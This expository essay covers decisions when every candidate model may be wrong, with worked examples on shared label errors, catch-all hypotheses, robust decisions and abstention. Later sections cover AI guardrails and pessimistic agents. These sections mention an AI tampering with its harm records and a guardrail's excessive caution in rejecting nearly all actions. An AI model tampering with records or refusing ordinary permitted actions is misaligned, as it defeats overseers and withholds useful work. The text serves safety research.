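Labels from the new setting don't help if they are wrong in the same way as the old ones. There are again two possible worlds, one where the recorded labels are correct and one where the truth is different but the recording process produces the same labels. Any recorded data set, including a held-out set, has the same probability in both worlds.

Suppose 5% of X-rays show a kind of fracture, and every doctor labels these X-rays healthy. On held-out scans, a network that reproduces the doctors' labels scores 100%, while a network that reads every scan correctly scores 95% because its correct readings of these fractures are counted as errors. An analyst who selects networks by held-out accuracy therefore chooses the wrong one. The members of an ensemble trained on these labels will tend to share the error, and unlabelled scans don't help the analyst detect it.

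Repeated labels would reveal independent mistakes by the doctors, but not a mistake they all make. Preference data for reward models can have both kinds of error. One person's lapse of attention shows up as disagreement with other people, but if most people favour longer answers regardless of quality, held-out preferences will have the same bias and won't reveal it.

Detecting a shared label error requires a measurement without that error, such as a more detailed scan or a later examination of the patient. This measurement can be limited to a random sample of cases. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the better method is reliable, checking 59 cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one label in a thousand is wrong, about 3,000 cases are needed for the same chance.

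## Deciding when the right explanation may be missing

People often have to act before they can collect the labels or measurements that would reveal a shared error. They can still allow for the possibility that every candidate model is wrong, but they have to judge how much to allow for it, because the data do not determine the amount.

### Reserving probability for "something else"

The simplest way to allow for a missing explanation is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that every named hypothesis is false. Suppose the forecaster in the rainy town gives 99% probability to the candidate that says it rains on 60% of days, and 1% to "something else". It then rains on 50 of the next 100 days. To update, the forecaster needs the probability of this record under "something else", which depends on what "something else" means.

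| Meaning of "something else" | Its posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Rain on 80% of days | Almost 0 |
| Any frequency of rain, all equally probable | 1% |
| Rain on 50% of days | 7% |
| A rule that fixes exactly which days were wet | Almost 100% |

The catch-all includes all of these and many others that nobody has thought of. Its likelihood is definite only if someone gives each of them a weight, which would require listing them first.

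The odds between named hypotheses do not depend on the catch-all, so some philosophers assign it no probability. But these odds are usually not enough to make a decision, because all the named hypotheses could still be improbable.

Statisticians have argued about this for decades. In a discussion reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2017), Lindley said that he might give other hypotheses a prior probability of ε, and that his stated probabilities applied within the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, so posterior probabilities from different experiments would not be comparable. *The Bayesian “catch-all” factor* (2014) allows a catch-all hypothesis if one can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. This is reasonable, but it excludes the cases where an analyst most needs the catch-all.

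The catch-all also matters when evidence rules out rival theories. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that eliminating all but one of the available theories does not justify accepting the last one if there are plausible alternatives nobody has conceived. In the rainy town, evidence against the 70% candidate supports both the 60% candidate and "something else".

### Why Bayesians expect to find the truth

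Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that, for some problems, a Bayesian's prior cannot contain suitable doubt about itself. In one example, an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. The agent succeeds if its probability for "periodic" eventually stays on the correct side of one half.

No finite stretch of digits can show whether a sequence is periodic, because every stretch has both periodic and non-periodic continuations. Suppose an agent never commits permanently to an answer on finite evidence. We can show it digits from a periodic sequence until its probability for "periodic" reaches one half, then digits from a non-periodic one until the probability falls below one half, and repeat this forever. The agent keeps changing its mind and never settles on the right answer.

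Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. For open-minded agents, failure is typical in a topological sense, meaning the sequences on which they succeed form a negligibly small set. Yet every Bayesian agent assigns probability zero to its own failure. Non-Bayesian methods also fail on this problem, but using one does not commit a person to being certain of success.

Belot argues that the troublesome sequences can't be dismissed as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, such as a demon deceiving us, because observation eventually rules out every false sequence in this problem. Belot also considers it unreasonable to forbid open-minded priors to someone watching a physical system that may be either chaotic or periodic, and adds a related problem that affects all priors. Suppose it snows on exactly the days when a forecaster gives snow a probability below one half. The forecasts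 are then badly calibrated, but a Bayesian forecaster is certain in advance that this won't happen.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument does not work against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the worry largely disappears if one considers large but finite numbers of observations. That helps with Belot's puzzle, where every possible sequence is among the hypotheses, but not with the forecaster who considers only 60% and 70% when the true frequency is 50%. *Deceptive Credences* (2020), which takes up the same dispute, describes the worst outcome as growing certain of a falsehood and being unable to tell this from growing certain of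 a truth.

### Choosing for the worst case nearby

Instead of naming the missing explanation, a decision-maker can ask how badly each action would turn out if the model were somewhat wrong. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, consider every distribution π whose KL divergence from the posterior π₀ is at most a radius C. They calculate each action's highest expected loss over this neighbourhood, and a cautious decision-maker chooses the action for which this is lowest. The worst distribution for an action has a simple form:

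π(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) · exp(λ · loss at θ)

It shifts probability towards outcomes with large losses, and λ increases with C.

Suppose a traveller's model gives a 1% chance that the road to the airport will be blocked. Missing the flight costs £1,000. Leaving at the usual time costs nothing extra, but the traveller will miss the flight if the road is blocked. Leaving early costs £20, and if the road is blocked, the chance of missing the flight falls to 25%. A hotel at the airport costs £80 and removes the risk. The table gives the highest expected cost of each choice, with the lowest in each row in bold.

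| Radius C | Worst-case chance of a blockage | Usual time | Leave early | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | **£10** | £23 | £80 |
| 0.001 | 1.5% | **£15** | £24 | £80 |
| 0.1 | 8.1% | £81 | **£40** | £80 |
| 1 | 35.7% | £357 | £109 | **£80** |

The choice changes at a radius of about 0.01 and again at about 0.56. The traveller can't tell from the records which radius is right. A thousand more ordinary trips would help estimate the 1% more precisely, but the radius has to cover whatever might make tomorrow different from those trips.

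Watson and Holmes call the choice of radius an open problem. One of their suggestions is to stop increasing it when 1% of the simulated outcomes carry 99% of the probability. This rule limits how extreme the calculation becomes, but it is unrelated to how wrong the model is. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' Approximate Models and Robust* (2016), a published reply, concludes from their proposals that the radius can only be set case by case.

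The radius is still useful for comparing decisions, since a choice that changes at a tiny radius needs more scrutiny. Watson and Holmes apply the method to a fictitious choice between a vaccination programme and the status quo. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses vary more, and vaccination becomes preferable at a very small radius. When they instead perturb the model at random, without favouring bad outcomes, the status quo is still more likely to be the better choice. The switch to vaccination therefore reflects the rule's emphasis on bad outcomes as well as the model's fragility.

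This kind of neighbourhood has a more serious weakness when a mechanism is missing. If the model gives a blockage zero probability, so does every distribution at a finite KL distance from it, and the traveller leaves at the usual time however large C is. An overconfident posterior causes nearly the same problem. For a bell curve, a radius of C can move the mean by at most √(2C) standard deviations. When the straight line is fitted to 10,000 points from x², the posterior standard deviation at x = 2 is 0.0053, so a radius of 1 moves the prediction by less than 0.01. Reaching the true value would take a radius of about 84,000, or a hundred times that with a hundred times as much data.

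Watson and Holmes also describe an older alternative, which mixes the model with an arbitrary distribution:

(1 − ε) · model + ε · anything

This rule is the catch-all with a worst-case assumption in place of a likelihood. If the traveller sets ε to 2% and assumes that "anything" means a blockage is certain, the chance of a blockage rises from 1% to 3%, and leaving early becomes the best choice. The rule works even if the model gives a blockage zero probability. But the traveller has to choose ε and know that a missed flight is the worst that can happen.

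### A guardrail for AI systems

Some researchers want to use similar rules to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The work is related to Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme, which aims to build systems that explain and predict instead of pursuing their own goals.

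They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, it cannot underestimate the true probability. To avoid giving absurd theories a veto, the guardrail considers only plausible ones:

1. Rank the theories by their posterior probability.
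2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

Suppose the true theory has prior probability P*. If the data come from this theory, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ · P* is at most δ. The analyst therefore chooses

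α < δ · P*

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays on the list permanently, and the guardrail never underestimates the harm. For example, if P* is 1% and the analyst accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0005. The result does not require independent observations, so it also covers data that an agent collects through its own actions.

If the true theory is missing, P* is zero and no positive α meets the condition. Suppose an AI system proposes to mix two cleaning products, and no theory on the list includes the reaction between them. Every theory might put the probability of harm below 1% when it is really 40%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would then approve the action, however small α is. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds need the true theory to have some prior weight. Without it, the posterior would still concentrate on the closest theories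 if the data are independent, but the bound on harm would not hold. A theory can fit past observations best and still be wrong about a new action.

To address this difficulty, Bengio and colleagues suggest research into bounds based on partial explanations. People often consider partial explanations of what could go wrong without a complete theory of the world, and bounds based on them might remove the need for a single correct model. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the errors of any neural network that would approximate the posterior.

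The approach can handle one kind of error that data cannot reveal. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, so the data cannot distinguish them before then. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper, but only because someone included both theories among the candidates.

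The drawback is excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions, where any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates. The true reward rule was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment measured how much reward the agent lost to caution, but not what happens when the true rule is missing.

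### An agent that defers to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) apply worst-case reasoning to an agent that plans ahead and can ask a mentor to choose an action for it. The agent takes its most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent asks the mentor to choose. It may also do so when a randomly drawn model of the world and of the mentor predicts that the mentor would do much better.

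If the true world is among the models, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event E, even if nobody has told it that E is bad. The proof gives each world model a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, observations can't distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction of the original's. A large enough β therefore keeps the twin under consideration, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

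The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the prior probability of its twin divided by w. If both w and c are 1%, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.999995. The agent then has to consider almost every model it has, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones.

Cohen and Hutter try to avoid leaving out the true model by using an enormous class of models. They argue that if the class contains every world a computer program can simulate, it is harmless to assume that it contains the true one. Nobody can compute the posterior over this class in general, but they hope that practical approximations will keep the useful properties. An approximation may still leave out the true world, and *Embedded Agency* denies that an agent inside its environment can hold an exact model of that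 environment.

Part of the argument holds even if every model in a finite list of N is wrong. One of them always has at least 1/N of the posterior, and its twin has a fixed fraction of that, so the agent can still avoid an unprecedented action. But the models must be able to represent which actions would cause the event. If none of them includes the reaction between the two cleaning products, no twin treats mixing them as a special event, unless it treats every new mixture that way.

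### Replacing one distribution with a set

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy describes it as a mathematical framework for the problem of non-realizability in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. Infra-Bayesianism also allows a hypothesis to be a set of distributions, which is correct if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory's basic objects, called infradistributions, generalize such sets.

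Suppose a forecaster knows that it rains on 10% of Sundays but knows nothing about other days. Carrying an umbrella incurs a loss of 3, and getting wet incurs a loss of 10. The hypothesis contains every distribution with 10% rain on Sundays, whatever the weather on other days. Without an umbrella, the worst expected loss is 1 on a Sunday and 10 on any other day, so the forecaster carries one except on Sundays. This keeps the expected loss to at most 1 on Sundays and 3 on other days, even though the forecaster has no correct model of the weather on those other days.

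This is the most direct of the replies to the objection that the truth may be missing, because the agent no longer needs an exact description of the world, only at least one set that contains the true distribution. If it rains on half of all Sundays, the claim is false and the forecaster's guarantee fails. A wider set is more likely to contain the true distribution but guarantees less, and a set of every possible distribution would make the forecaster carry an umbrella every day. Learning is also harder to define, because updating each distribution in a set separately does not generally give a good rule for decisions, which is partly why infradistributions carry additional information.

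### When to abstain or ask for help

An agent that may lack the right explanation can also decline to decide. Suppose a hospital's network misreads 1% of scans, each mistake costs £1,000, and a specialist who is always right charges £20 per scan. The hospital could refer only the scans that trigger a warning signal.

| Scans referred | Average cost per scan |
|---|---|
| None | £10.00 |
| All | £20.00 |
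| 80% of the misread scans and 5% of the others | £3.15 |
| 5% of the misread scans and 5% of the others | £10.50 |

Referral is worthwhile if the error rate among the referred scans is above 20/1,000, or 2%. The signal in the third row raises that rate to 14%. The signal in the last row leaves it at 1%, so the hospital would do better with no referrals.

A signal based on disagreement among models can perform like the one in the last row, or never trigger, if the models all make the same mistake. The pessimistic agent has the same problem, because it stops asking its mentor when its models agree that the mentor would do no better. The signal has to come from a source that doesn't share the models' mistake, such as a check on whether the scan comes from an unfamiliar machine.

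Without an informative signal, the hospital can still choose between referring every scan and referring none. If each mistake cost £5,000, referring none would cost an average of £50 per scan, so referring them all at £20 each would be better. The hospital needs only the overall error rate and the two costs to make this choice, but it has to measure that rate on scans like the ones it will receive.

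The specialist must also be right where the network is wrong. If every doctor misreads the same kind of fracture as the network, the hospital pays £20 for a second wrong reading.
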